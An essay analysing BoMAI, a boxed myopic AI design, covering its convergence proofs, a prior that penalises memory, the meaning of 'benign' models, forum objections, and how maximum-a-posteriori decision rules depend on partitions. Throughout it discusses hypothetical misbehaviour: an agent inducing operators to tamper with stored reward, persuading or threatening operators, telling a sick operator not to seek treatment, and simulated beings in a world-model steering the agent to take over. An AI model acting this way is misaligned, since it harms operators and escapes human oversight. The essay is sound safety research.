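The first of these limits needs a separate proof because BoMAI sees less and less of the mentor. With probability 1, the true model's posterior probability always stays above some positive number z. The MAP model is at least as probable as the true one, so its posterior probability also stays above z. Suppose the two models disagree by at least ε about the probability of some course of events under the mentor. BoMAI must give those events a probability of at least zε, and if they happened, the odds between the two models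 would change by a factor of at least 1/(1 − ε). So whenever the models disagree this much, BoMAI expects to learn at least a fixed amount from the mentor, which keeps p above a fixed positive level. Since p falls to 0, a disagreement that large can occur only finitely often.

The limit for BoMAI's own policy follows from Hutter's 2009 result on the minimum description length principle, which selects the model that gives the shortest code for the model and the data together. If a model's code length is the logarithm of one over its prior probability, this is the MAP model. Hutter proved that if a countable class of models contains the true one, the selected model's predictions converge to the truth with probability 1. They converge in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event, including events in the distant future.

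The agent may never settle on one model. Suppose a coin has a fixed bias. One model describes it correctly, and in a rival model the bias drifts up and down as it converges to the same value. The evidence can favour first one model and then the other for ever, but the switching eventually hardly matters because the two models make almost the same predictions.

Relying on a single model can make learning much slower. In the simplest case, every model predicts one definite sequence, and the learner uses the simplest model that the data have not yet refuted. If the true model is the millionth simplest, the learner can make 999,999 mistakes before reaching it. If all the surviving models voted with suitable weights, each mistake would eliminate at least half of the remaining weight, so the learner would make only about 40 mistakes. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* reports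 the same gap for probabilistic models. The bound on errors is proportional to 1/w(μ) for a single model and to ln(1/w(μ)) for the mixture, where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true model. In general, the larger bound cannot be improved.

Once the predictions are accurate, the theorem about reward takes one line:

V(π*, μ) ≈ V(π*, ν̂) ≥ V(πʰ, ν̂) ≈ V(πʰ, μ)

The two approximations hold because the MAP model predicts both policies accurately. The inequality in the middle holds because BoMAI chose π* as the best policy in that model. Since BoMAI follows π* more and more of the time, its actual policy πᴮ, which includes the episodes with the mentor, eventually does at least as well as the mentor:

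lim inf [V(πᴮ, μ) − V(πʰ, μ)] ≥ 0, with probability 1

The BoMAI paper calls this human-level intelligence, though the guaranteed level depends on how capable the mentor is. It also predicts that BoMAI will do far better than that, on the grounds that probably no human comes close to learning everything that could be learned from what humans observe. This prediction is speculation and not part of the theorem.

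An agent that plans with many models can have this kind of guarantee too. Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent called Mentee, which explores with a mentor in much the same way but plans with the whole Bayes mixture. It matches its mentor in the limit, and the probability that it calls on the mentor falls to 0.

### Reward as a number in memory

A model can predict everything BoMAI sees and still make BoMAI ambitious. By the time the door opens, the operator has entered all the episode's rewards, but the computer stores them in memory as numbers that somebody could change later. BoMAI can therefore have two models that differ only in what counts as the reward.

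| | Reward if nobody tampers with the memory | Reward if somebody later changes the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Operator model: reward is what the operator enters | What the operator entered | What the operator entered |
| Memory model: reward is what the computer's memory holds | What the operator entered | The changed number |

As long as nobody tampers with the memory, the two models give the same probability to everything BoMAI observes. Bayes' rule then multiplies both models' probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however long BoMAI runs. The prediction theorems don't help tell the models apart, because the theorems cover only the policies that BoMAI and the mentor follow, and both models may predict correctly under those.

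The two models can still lead to very different plans. If BoMAI used the memory model, it might try to trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that would put a 1 in the right memory cell. Influence over the outside world would then be useful even to an agent that cares only about the current episode. If the memory model had the higher prior, BoMAI would choose it, and the sealed room would no longer make BoMAI unambitious.

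A reader of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* pointed out that the problem would disappear in the limit, because BoMAI could act on a false memory model only a finite number of times. Each attempt to tamper would test a prediction on which the models disagree, and the false model would lose probability. Cohen replied that he wanted a proof that did not rely on the agent taking dangerous actions along the way. Avoiding those actions requires a prior that favours the operator model from the start.

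### A prior that penalises memory

Each of BoMAI's world-models is a program for a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The machine reads BoMAI's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes observations and rewards on a third. It does its calculations on two work tapes, a short one with ℓ cells and another of unlimited length. The machine can write observations and rewards only during an episode, when it cannot move along the unlimited tape and so has to do its calculations on the short one. Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape.

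The prior probability of a model is proportional to β^ℓ times a factor that depends on the program, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the number of cells the model needs on the short tape. Every extra cell makes the model less probable. If β is 0.5, a model that needs 100 more cells than another starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable, other things being equal.

Because the room is sealed, a model can use fewer cells on the short tape. Nothing BoMAI does during an episode can affect the outside world until the door opens, so a model can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and compute the changes afterwards on the unlimited tape. The operator model can do this because its reward depends only on what is in the room. The memory model also has to produce the reward during the episode, but its reward depends on what the operator will do after leaving and whether that will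 lead to someone changing the memory. It therefore has to simulate part of the outside world on the short tape, and the penalty for doing so is meant to make the model less probable.

A program could also store information in the machine's internal states, and a machine can have any finite number of these. The extended version of 2021 therefore measures a model's space as ℓ + log₂ S, where S is the number of states, so doubling the number of states counts as adding one cell. The prior becomes proportional to β^Space / (S² × N), where N is the number of machines with S states.

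Cohen first tried penalising computing time, in a version that also needed an "amnesia antechamber". He explained in the forum discussion that an ordinary speed prior, which favours fast programs, gives zero probability to any sequence that goes on for ever. A Bayes mixture can cope with this, but an agent that selects a single model needs the true one to have a positive prior. He therefore penalised only the time a model uses per episode, and did the same when he switched from time to memory. The penalty counts once, in the model's prior, while the evidence for the model builds up with every episode. Even a severe penalty on memory therefore can't keep a small model the most probable for ever if it predicts badly.

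### What "benign" means

A benign model is meant to be one in which the reward for an episode does not depend on anything BoMAI causes outside the room. But a model is only a program that turns actions into observations and rewards, and it may contain nothing we would recognise as a room or an outside world, so the paper defines "benign" by comparing the model's rewards with things in the real world.

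A real-world feature is anything about the world that has a value between 0 and 1, such as the reward that the operator last entered. A world-model models a feature if, for every sequence of actions and at every step, the model's rewards have the same probabilities as the feature's values would have in the real world. An agent that maximises reward in such a model also maximises the feature. The model is benign if it models a feature whose value in each episode does not causally depend on any effect that BoMAI's actions in that episode have on the outside world.

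The operator model is benign because the operator enters the reward before BoMAI's actions can affect anything outside the room. The memory model is non-benign, as is any model that corresponds to no real-world feature. "Benign" has a weaker meaning here than usual, since a benign model can still imply that the best way to earn reward is to deceive the operator inside the room.

### Eventual benignity

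The last theorem needs a second assumption, Space Requirements. A model is ε-accurate if its predictions about the whole future differ from the truth by at most ε in total variation, given the policy the agent is following. The assumption is that, for a small enough ε, every non-benign ε-accurate model uses more space than the true model, with probability 1. The idea is that any accurate model has to simulate the room, and also simulating some of the outside world takes extra memory. The evidence for this assumption is only preliminary.

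The Eventual Benignity theorem then states that

lim P(from some episode onwards, every MAP model is benign) = 1, as β → 0

By Hutter's result, the MAP model is ε-accurate from some episode onwards. If β is small enough, it is also very likely that the MAP model will eventually use no more space than the true model. By assumption, any ε-accurate model that is not benign uses more space than the true model, so in that case the MAP model must be benign.

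The proof that a small β keeps out the larger models starts by combining all models that need more space than the true one into a single weighted average. Hutter had shown that the probability that such an average fits the data at least c times as well as the true model infinitely often is at most 1/c. So if the true model's prior is more than c times the combined prior of the larger models, the probability that one of them keeps returning as the MAP model is less than 1/c.

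With the original prior, how small β should be depends on f, the true program's share of the prior probability of all programs with the same ℓ. The true program's prior is proportional to f × β^ℓ, and the programs with more cells have a combined prior proportional to β^(ℓ+1) + β^(ℓ+2) + … = β^(ℓ+1)/(1 − β). The ratio of the two is f(1 − β)/β, so this argument requires a β slightly below f/c. If f is one in a million and the designer accepts a 1% risk of failure, β should be about 10⁻⁸. Each extra cell then divides a model's prior probability by a hundred million, and BoMAI needs correspondingly strong evidence before it will adopt a model that uses one. The theorems about learning hold for any positive β, but a smaller β can make learning much slower.

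In practice, the designer would not know f without knowing the true program. The theorem also gives no number of episodes after which BoMAI can be considered safe. For the period before that, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* argues informally that BoMAI should learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens long before it can plan anything dangerous outside. Episodes with the mentor can quickly teach it about the door, while a dangerous plan would require a detailed picture of a world that it never sees directly.

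## How much of BoMAI's restraint comes from the rule?

BoMAI has four features that could explain its lack of ambition: the sealed room, the one-episode horizon, the penalty on memory, and its reliance on the MAP model. Only the last is a version of the most-probable-world rule. To see how much the rule contributes, we can remove each feature in turn and ask whether the agent would then have a reason to seek power outside the room.

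### The room and the horizon

Suppose BoMAI's MAP model is true and has a posterior probability so close to 1 that planning with it is the same as planning with the Bayes mixture. An episode has 100 steps, and honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step. BoMAI could instead spend ten steps, earning nothing, on persuading someone to help it take control of its reward. With probability 0.9 this works and BoMAI earns 1 per step from then on. Otherwise it earns nothing more. In the sealed room, however, the helper has to leave before doing anything, so BoMAI gets no reward for the rest of the episode.

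| | Honest work | Taking control |
|---|---|---|
| Open room, agent cares about ten episodes | 600 | 0.9 × 990 = 891 |
| Open room, agent cares about one episode | 60 | 0.9 × 90 = 81 |
| Sealed room, agent cares about ten episodes | 600 | 0.9 × 900 = 810 |
| Sealed room, agent cares about one episode | 60 | 0 |

Honest work is the better plan only when the agent has both the room and the short horizon. In the other three cases, an agent that plans with its most probable model takes control. More learning would not stop it, because the model is already right. A short horizon helps a little by itself. If the persuasion took 50 steps, taking control in an open room would be worth only 45 in a single episode, but a designer could rarely be sure that no quicker plan existed.

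The room and the horizon can also restrain an agent without the rule. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* suggests using the same room for "AI debate", in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Either debater would normally have an incentive to gain power and settle the debate in its own favour. The paper proposes sealing both debaters in with the judge and making both lose if the door opens early. This argument doesn't require a debater to plan with a single model.

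One commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* attributed BoMAI's safety to the ease of manipulating its operator. The commenter argued that if manipulation is the easiest way to get full reward, the agent will do that and not attempt anything harder, such as escaping. An operator who is hard to manipulate would therefore make BoMAI more dangerous. Cohen disagreed only because he thought the box would be secure, and he accepted that the commenter would be right if it were not.

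### The penalty on memory

Without the memory penalty, BoMAI might give a higher prior to the memory model, in which tampering with the stored reward is beneficial, than to the operator model. The rule would then make matters worse. Suppose the memory model has a weight of 0.6 and the operator model 0.4, and a plan to have someone tamper with the memory raises the episode's reward by 20 in the memory model but lowers it by 40 in the operator model. A mixture planner calculates an expected loss of 4 (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 40) and rejects the plan. A MAP planner uses only the memory model, calculates a gain of 20, and goes ahead. The rule can therefore add restraint only if the prior already ranks a benign model first.

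### Replacing the MAP model with a mixture

Now suppose that BoMAI keeps the room, the horizon and the penalty, but plans with the Bayes mixture. Let ε be the combined posterior weight of all the non-benign models. The value of a policy π is then

V(π, mixture) = (1 − ε) × V(π, benign) + ε × V(π, non-benign)

where the two values on the right are weighted averages over the models of each kind. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so over an episode of m steps each value lies between 0 and m. The non-benign models can therefore shift the comparison between two policies by at most ε × m. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, that is a tenth of a unit of reward. It could never persuade the agent to make the operator leave twenty steps early, at a cost of 12 units of honest work.

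The memory model could still change the choice between two answers with nearly equal rewards. Suppose answer X earns 80 over the episode in every model. Answer Y earns 79.99 from the operator, but it contains a suggestion that would later lead someone to raise the stored rewards, so it earns 100 in the memory model. If the memory model has a weight of 0.001, the mixture values Y at 0.999 × 79.99 + 0.001 × 100, or about 80.01, and an agent planning with the mixture chooses Y. BoMAI, planning with the operator model, chooses X. If the operator would give both answers exactly 80, the mixture planner would still choose Y, while BoMAI breaks ties arbitrarily and could choose either.

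The rule removes a small but systematic pull towards influencing the outside world. The pull is small because rewards are bounded and episodes are short, which also protects a mixture planner from anything like Pascal's mugging. If an episode lasted a million steps, a world-model with a weight of 0.001 could contribute up to 1,000 units of expected reward.

The rule matters even less when the memory penalty is severe. If the Space Requirements assumption holds, the β used in the proof of eventual benignity gives the accurate non-benign models a combined prior probability less than 1/c of the true model's. As long as the true environment generates the data, the expected ratio of their posterior probability to the true model's never exceeds its starting value. With c = 100 and 100-step episodes, they would shift a mixture planner's estimate of episode reward by less than one unit on average.

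Cohen saw a further advantage in the rule, as a defence against a stranger kind of non-benign model. A program might predict BoMAI's observations by simulating a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings work out that someone is using their universe's output as predictions, predict accurately for a while to gain influence, and then distort their predictions to steer the agent. Cohen thought that if such models made up a tenth or even a fiftieth of a Bayes mixture, they could cooperate to take over our world. He thought they could not combine in this way against a MAP planner, because it uses only the most probable model.

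Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, didn't see how the MAP choice helped. If simulated beings are the simplest way to make good predictions, a model that contains them may well be the most probable one. Cohen put the chance that such models would dominate at about one in five under the prior he was then using, and agreed that this chance was very high.

### Why the difference fades

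Cohen also remarked in the forum discussion that BoMAI approaches Bayes-optimal reasoning, because MAP planning approaches planning with the full mixture. The earlier example shows why. Short answers earn a reward half the time in model A and nine times in ten in model B. If B is true, each short answer multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.44 on average (the geometric mean). If B starts with odds of 1 to 9, it typically leads by about 175 to 1 after twenty short answers and by about 275,000 to 1 after forty. By then A has almost no weight in the mixture, so it makes little difference that BoMAI ignores it. Some other models keep significant weight much longer, but only because their predictions are becoming almost the same as the true model's.

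Any restraint that comes from ignoring rival models therefore fades as evidence accumulates. It is greatest early on, when several models are still plausible. But the MAP model is also most likely to be wrong then, and no theorem guarantees that it will be benign.

The rule makes a lasting difference in one case, when a rival model differs from the MAP model only about actions that nobody has tried. The memory model, for example, keeps its weight relative to the operator model as long as nobody tampers, so a mixture planner would keep giving answer Y in close calls until an attempt at tampering tested the memory model.

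The rule can also make a lasting difference for the worse. Another commenter described a model that correctly predicts what happens when BoMAI acts as the mentor would, but falsely predicts zero reward for every other action except one that it promotes. Suppose the mentor's best answer earns 30, the promoted answer earns 31, and an untried answer would earn 90. If this model has a weight of 0.6 and an accurate one has 0.4, BoMAI gives the promoted answer every time and never discovers the mistake. A mixture planner values the untried answer at 0.4 × 90 = 36, more than 31, so it tries that answer and finds that the first model is wrong. Cohen replied that a model that selects which answer to promote by its effects outside the room would have to compute those effects, so his assumptions would rule it out, and that a model that selects on any other basis would be benign.

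MAP and mixture planning can also converge on the same mistake. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), posterior probability can concentrate on the model closest to the process that generated the data, even if that model is false. BoMAI's theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the prior includes the true environment, but the prior in a practical approximation might not. According to the same work, averaging over models avoids the overconfidence of selecting a single best one.

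*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would keep a posterior over competing theories. It argues that a system that fails to represent its uncertainty can be both wrong and overconfident, and so more likely to cause harm. BoMAI plans without this protection, although it uses its full set of probabilities to decide when to call the mentor.

### Is trial and error enough?

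Christiano also thought that trial and error would deal with the memory model in the limit, so he argued that the limit theorem would hold without the "amnesia antechamber", a device in the original design that could make the operator forget the episode on leaving. Cohen had added the device to exclude memory models.

Christiano concluded that Cohen was aiming for something stronger than the theorem proves. A limit theorem allows any finite number of disasters, as long as the agent is still running afterwards. Christiano also doubted that the antechamber achieved this stronger aim, since many things besides the computer's memory could cause similar trouble. Cohen accepted that there might be other kinds of harmful model, but still saw value in a proof that needed no dangerous tests.

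Cohen also considered having the mentor control a long run of episodes at the start. This could rule out the memory models before BoMAI first took over, but BoMAI's model might still be inaccurate when it began to act. For a period after that, a confused BoMAI might be dangerous in the way a confused self-driving car is. Cohen could not think of a plausible model that would be dangerous in this period, but he gave this little weight because it had taken him months to notice the memory model.

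Christiano's point applies equally to the memory penalty that later replaced the antechamber, since the theorem is still about the limit. If trial and error eliminates the memory model, the restraint comes from the evidence, which would restrain a mixture planner in much the same way. If BoMAI avoids the memory model from the start, the restraint comes from the prior. The rule is not the main source of restraint in either case.

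### Objections to a prior that Cohen replaced

Some of the most technical objections in the forum concerned a prior that BoMAI no longer uses. That prior penalised a model's computing time but didn't count the time needed to produce the description of its Turing machine. In Christiano's example, simulating the room takes at least 10¹⁵ steps and each step multiplies the prior by 0.999, so a model that runs the simulation is penalised by a factor of about e to the power of 10¹². A rival model's machine description could instead include a lookup table of precomputed predictions for the first N episodes. This would avoid nearly all of the penalty and add only the few bits needed to specify N.

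The honest model would become the most probable only once N was too large to specify in about 10¹² bits. Since a short program can specify an enormous number, that would take more episodes than we could hope to run. Until then, the penalty on time would achieve nothing. Cohen conceded the point, and in May 2019 he changed the prior to depend on the number of states in the Turing machine.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about decision theory, raised a different problem with penalising time. A classical computer may need exponential time to simulate quantum physics, so the rule would heavily penalise the true model. A model containing simulated beings who had discovered fast approximations could then rank above it. Cohen replied that a program that predicts well and also plans a betrayal must be slower than one that only predicts well. Dai answered that the program planning a betrayal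 might still be shorter, because a few lines of code could describe beings who would invent the approximation.

The version published in 2020 penalises memory instead of time, and Cohen declared two of the original assumptions obsolete. The change weakens Dai's objection, because a classical computer can simulate a quantum system in a modest amount of memory if it has enough time. The simulated beings may still be a problem, because computation between episodes remains unpenalised. They could plan then and leave a compact set of predictions on the short tape. The Space Requirements assumption excludes such a model if it is accurate and non-benign. But the reason given for the assumption is that simulating the outside world during an episode takes extra memory, which does not clearly apply to a model that does its planning between episodes.

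### Does modelling more of the world take more memory?

Nobody can test the Space Requirements assumption on BoMAI itself, so Cohen and colleagues tested the looser claim that an agent needs more memory to model a larger environment. *The Embeddings World and Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) also describes BoMAI as impractical.

They used the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for reinforcement learners, as it stood on 3 September 2019. For each task, they selected the entry with the smallest neural network among those that scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and the size of the environment by the number of dimensions in its state. They left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels, and some tasks had no suitable entry.

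| Task | State dimensions | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger environments tend to go with wider networks, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. The two entries of 11 are probably mistakes, since Walker2d normally has 17 dimensions and Ant has 111, but correcting them lowers the correlation only to about 0.85.

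This only weakly supports the assumption. The networks were mostly built to choose actions, whereas a world-model has to predict observations and rewards. The programmers had no particular reason to make the networks as small as possible, and a width of 64 appears three times in the table. Difficulty seems to matter as well as size, because the hardcore version of BipedalWalker has the same number of dimensions as the ordinary one, but its network is four times as wide.

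The test also compares unrelated tasks, while the assumption compares a model of the room with a model of the room and part of the world outside. Cohen and colleagues say the next step would be to compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, and they do not claim to have settled the matter. Even a perfect trend would not prove the assumption, because it covers every accurate non-benign model and a single compact exception could break it.

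David Krueger, another participant in the forum discussion, suggested a possible exception. To predict what the operator will type, a model has to represent the operator's thoughts, including thoughts about what happens after leaving the room. The model might reuse that representation to predict the outside world with little extra computation. Cohen answered that the operator would not imagine everything an accurate model needs to know about the outside, so the model would still need some extra computation. Krueger was objecting to the earlier assumption about computing time, but his objection applies equally to memory.

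### What the operator takes out of the room

Dai's other main objection, which doesn't depend on the prior, is that BoMAI has every reason to influence the operator, who gives it rewards and eventually goes home. Dai imagined BoMAI talking the operator into a worldview that called for generous rewards, or giving a series of answers that felt so insightful that the operator wanted to share them. If episodes and answers were long enough, he put the probability that something like this would be BoMAI's best strategy above 0.9. He feared that bad but very persuasive ideas would spread and permanently limit what humanity could achieve. BoMAI wouldn't be aiming for this, but the most-probable-world rule doesn't protect against it, because persuasion earns reward in the true model.

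Cohen replied that surprising outcomes are unlikely unless something is optimising for them. An operator who became devoted to BoMAI would probably not be able to take over the world, and BoMAI would gain nothing by giving them that ability. If an operator were hypnotised, the designers could change the setup, for example by adding a second person who watches the first and can end the episode. Dai thought that making repeated changes would itself be dangerous. If some forms of manipulation are catastrophic, a team that blocks each form as it appears and then tries again is more likely to encounter a catastrophic one than a team that abandons the design after the first failure.

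The room itself can create bad incentives. In another of Dai's examples, an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If they do, BoMAI still has an incentive to say no, because leaving for the hospital would end the episode and BoMAI would earn no reward for the remaining steps. Cohen accepted that BoMAI can only be relied on for tasks whose results the operator can judge without leaving.

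Cohen and colleagues add that BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. They don't consider this extremely dangerous, because BoMAI can affect anything there only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

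## Does the choice depend on how the possible worlds are divided up?

An agent needs a list of worlds before it can pick the most probable one. BoMAI's designers supply a list by specifying a class of world-models, but the most-probable-world rule itself does not. Any such list is a partition, which divides the possibilities into exclusive cells that together cover everything. The same possibilities can be partitioned in many ways, and an agent that follows the rule can choose differently depending on the partition.

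### Light rain and heavy rain

Suppose a dry day has probability 0.4 and rain has probability 0.6. Taking an umbrella is worth 8 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Rain is more probable, so an agent following the rule takes the umbrella. But suppose the agent distinguishes light rain from heavy rain.

| | Dry (0.4) | Light rain (0.3) | Heavy rain (0.3) | Expected utility |
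|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave it at home | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Dry is now the most probable cell, so the agent leaves the umbrella at home, although the chance of getting wet is still 0.6. The expected utilities haven't changed, because splitting a cell only splits one term of the sum. Here, 0.6 × 0 becomes 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0. If the two kinds of rain had different payoffs, the utility of "rain" would be their weighted average, and the total would still be the same.

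The extra distinction need not have anything to do with the weather. An agent that splits rain according to whether a coin lands heads or tails also leaves its umbrella behind. If it splits dry days by the same coin, each dry cell has probability 0.2 and each rainy cell has probability 0.3, so it takes the umbrella again. The trouble comes from dividing some possibilities more finely than others, and there is no neutral standard of fineness. If an agent divided wet days by rainfall and dry days by temperature, for example, someone would have to decide how many degrees count for as much as a millimetre.

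An agent that can choose any partition can make almost any possibility the most probable one. A storm with a probability of 0.01 becomes the most probable cell if the agent divides the other 0.99 into a hundred equal cells of 0.0099. This doesn't work if another state has more than half the probability even on the finest partition the agent might use, because the cell containing that state remains the most probable however the agent merges cells.

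We can't tell whether the rule restrains an agent's ambition until we know the agent's partition. Suppose the earlier bid for power, which beats the status quo only if it succeeds, now has only a 10% chance of success. An agent that treats failure as a single cell declines to bid. If it instead lists ten ways of failing, each with a 9% probability, success is the most probable cell and the agent bids. Splitting success can have the opposite effect. If an agent has a 60% chance of success, divided equally between two routes to power, each route has a 30% probability and failure has 40%, so the agent leaves things as they are.

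One obvious repair is to let the agent distinguish two states only if some act has different utilities in them, but a small change in utility can then reverse the choice. Light and heavy rain would count as one cell, and the agent would take the umbrella. But if heavy rain soaks the agent's shoes a little, so that taking the umbrella is worth 7.9 there instead of 8, they become two cells and the agent leaves the umbrella at home.

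Even an option that nobody would choose can separate light rain from heavy rain. Suppose the agent could wear rubber boots instead, which are worth 3 on a dry day, 3 in light rain and 5 in heavy rain. The boots are worse than the umbrella in all weathers. But adding them puts light and heavy rain in separate cells, because the boots are worth different amounts in each. Dry then becomes the most probable cell, and the agent takes neither the boots nor the umbrella.

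### A hundred hazards

The problem is extreme when the cells are fully specified states. Take 100 independent hazards, each with a probability of 0.4. A state in which k particular hazards occur and the others don't has probability

0.4^k × 0.6^(100 − k)

Suppose there are 100 independent hazards, each with a probability of 0.4. Each additional hazard in a state multiplies that state's probability by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so the most probable state is the one in which no hazard occurs. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. An agent that acts on the most probable state therefore acts as if nothing will go wrong.

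About 40 of the hazards will probably occur, and there is a 97% chance that the number will be between 30 and 50. Any particular set of 40 hazards is about 11 million times less probable than none at all, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sets, so the probability that exactly 40 hazards occur is 0.08. An agent that divided the same possibilities by the number of hazards that occur would find 40 the most probable number. If it considered only whether any hazard will occur, it would find "at least one" almost certain.

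Suppose that each hazard costs 1, and that insurance against all of them costs 5. The agent that expects 40 hazards buys the insurance, as does an expected-utility maximiser, while the agent that expects none does not. The repair from the umbrella case works here only because the hazards are equally expensive, so that the total depends on how many occur. If they had different costs, and no two combinations added up to the same total, every state would be a separate cell again and the agent would go uninsured. The same goes for a plan with a hundred steps, each with a 0.4 chance of failing. The agent would treat the plan as certain to succeed. (Smaller risks compound in the same way, only more slowly.)

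The model version can avoid this. A single world-model can represent all 100 hazards as independent, each with probability 0.4. An agent that picks this model takes expectations inside it, so it expects 40 hazards and buys the insurance. How much uncertainty the agent considers therefore depends on how much each cell contains. If one cell contains everything, and the agent takes expectations inside it, the rule is expected-utility maximisation. If every cell is a fully specified state, the agent plans without any uncertainty.

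### Where is the peak?

Many quantities vary continuously, so any exact value usually has a probability of zero. The usual substitute for the most probable value is the peak of the probability density, the curve whose area over an interval gives the interval's probability. But the peak can move when we measure the quantity on a different scale.

Suppose an agent is unsure how long a pump will last. Its median estimate is 10 years, and its beliefs about the natural logarithm of the lifetime follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The agent could equally well think in terms of pumps used per year, which is 1 divided by the lifetime. If x is the lifetime and y is the same quantity on another scale, then

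density of y = density of x × |dx/dy|

The second factor corrects for how the new scale stretches some intervals and shrinks others. With u = ln(x/10), each scale has a different peak.

| Scale | Density proportional to | Peak | Lifetime at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime in years | exp(−u − u²/2) | u = −1 | 3.7 years |
| Logarithm of lifetime | exp(−u²/2) | u = 0 | 10 years |
| Pumps used per year | exp(u − u²/2) | u = 1 | 27 years |

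All three rows describe the same beliefs. On every scale, the probability that the pump fails within five years is about 0.24. An expected-utility maximiser deciding whether to buy a spare for a five-year project would weigh the price against this probability. An agent that acts on the peak buys the spare if it thinks in years, because it expects the pump to fail after 3.7 years. If it thinks in pumps per year, it expects the pump to last 27 years and does not buy the spare.

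This difficulty does not arise in linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems, where acting on the most probable value is optimal, because the bell curve and the squared loss are defined on the same scale. If the agent's loss were the squared error in years, its best estimate of the pump's lifetime would be the mean, about 16.5 years, which is not the peak on any of the three scales.

### All-or-nothing loss

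Statisticians often justify the peak as the best estimate under all-or-nothing loss, also called 0–1 loss. An estimate a of an unknown x costs nothing if it is within some tolerance d, and 1 otherwise, however large the error:

L(a, x) = 0 if |a − x| < d, and 1 otherwise

The expected loss is 1 minus the probability that x lies within d of the estimate. The best estimate is therefore the centre of the window of width 2d that contains the most probability. When d is small, the probability in a window is roughly 2d times the density at its centre, so it seems the best estimate should approach the peak of the density as d shrinks to zero.

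Bassett and Deride (2016) showed in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* that this is not true in general, although several textbooks treat it as if it were. Their counterexample is a continuous density with a single highest point, at 0, where its height is 1 and from which it falls very steeply on both sides. It also has plateaus just to the right of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The plateau near n has a height of 1 − 1/2ⁿ and is about 1/2ⁿ wide, so the plateaus become taller and narrower but never reach a height of 1.

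If the tolerance is 1/8, a window centred on the peak contains a probability of about 0.17, because the curve drops quickly. The plateau at 2 is lower than the peak, but it is flat and about as wide as the window, so a window there contains about 0.18. The best estimate is therefore just above 2. With a tolerance of 1/32 it is just above 4, and with 1/128 it is just above 6. As the tolerance shrinks, the best estimate moves further from the peak.

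Bassett and Deride also found a condition that rules out such cases. For some height, the region where the density exceeds that height must be bounded and contain an interval (or a ball, if there are several unknowns). The best estimates then have a limit point, and every limit point is a peak. The counterexample fails the condition because infinitely many plateaus rise above any height below 1. Densities with a single hump meet the condition, as do all log-concave densities (those whose logarithm curves downwards everywhere), such as the bell curve.

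Without the condition, a weaker result holds as long as the density is finite. Any peak is the limit of estimates whose scores approach the best possible score. With a tolerance of 1/128, the window around 0 has probability 0.0143, and the window on the plateau has probability 0.0154. The two estimates score almost equally well, but an agent might act very differently depending on whether it takes x to be 0 or 6.

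Even where the condition holds, it doesn't determine which scale to use. The pump's density has a single hump on all three scales, so the best estimate approaches the peak on each, but the same tolerance covers a different range of lifetimes depending on the scale. A tolerance of 0.001 pumps per year covers about nine months on either side of a 27-year lifetime, but only five days on either side of 3.7 years. The wider window favours the longer lifetime. Few agents have all-or-nothing losses, either. An agent with no spare pump would usually rather be wrong by a month than by a decade.

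### Universal machines

When an agent acts on the most probable model, its choice also depends on what counts as one model. Suppose three programs make identical predictions and each has a posterior probability of 0.2, while a fourth program makes different predictions and has a probability of 0.4. The shared predictions have a total probability of 0.6, but the fourth program is the MAP model. Cohen and colleagues index BoMAI's world-models by machine and memory limit, so BoMAI ranks two machines separately even if they make the same predictions.

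Evidence can eventually correct this if the rival's predictions differ from the true model's. In the earlier example of short and long answers, each short answer multiplied the odds in favour of the true model by about 1.44 on average. Dividing the true model's weight equally among a thousand machines would lower its weight in the ranking by a factor of 1,000, which about nineteen more short answers would make up. But if the models differ only about actions that nobody tries, no evidence will ever correct the ranking.

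A model can also be too inclusive. In the forum discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen considered a prior based only on the length of a machine's description, which in effect favours machines with few internal states. He rejected it because the dominant world-models would just be universal Turing machines, which would defeat the purpose of using a MAP model instead of a Bayes mixture.

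A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine. Cohen didn't explain in his comment how one could serve as a world-model, but the published design suggests a way. The universal machine could read the start of its tape of random bits as a program and run it. A particular program of k bits would come up with probability 2^−k, so the machine's predictions would be an average of the predictions of every program it can run, weighted towards shorter programs. Conditioning on what BoMAI has seen would shift the weight towards programs that had predicted well, just as Bayes' rule does. This single model would therefore be a Bayes mixture, and an agent that planned with it would in effect maximise expected utility.

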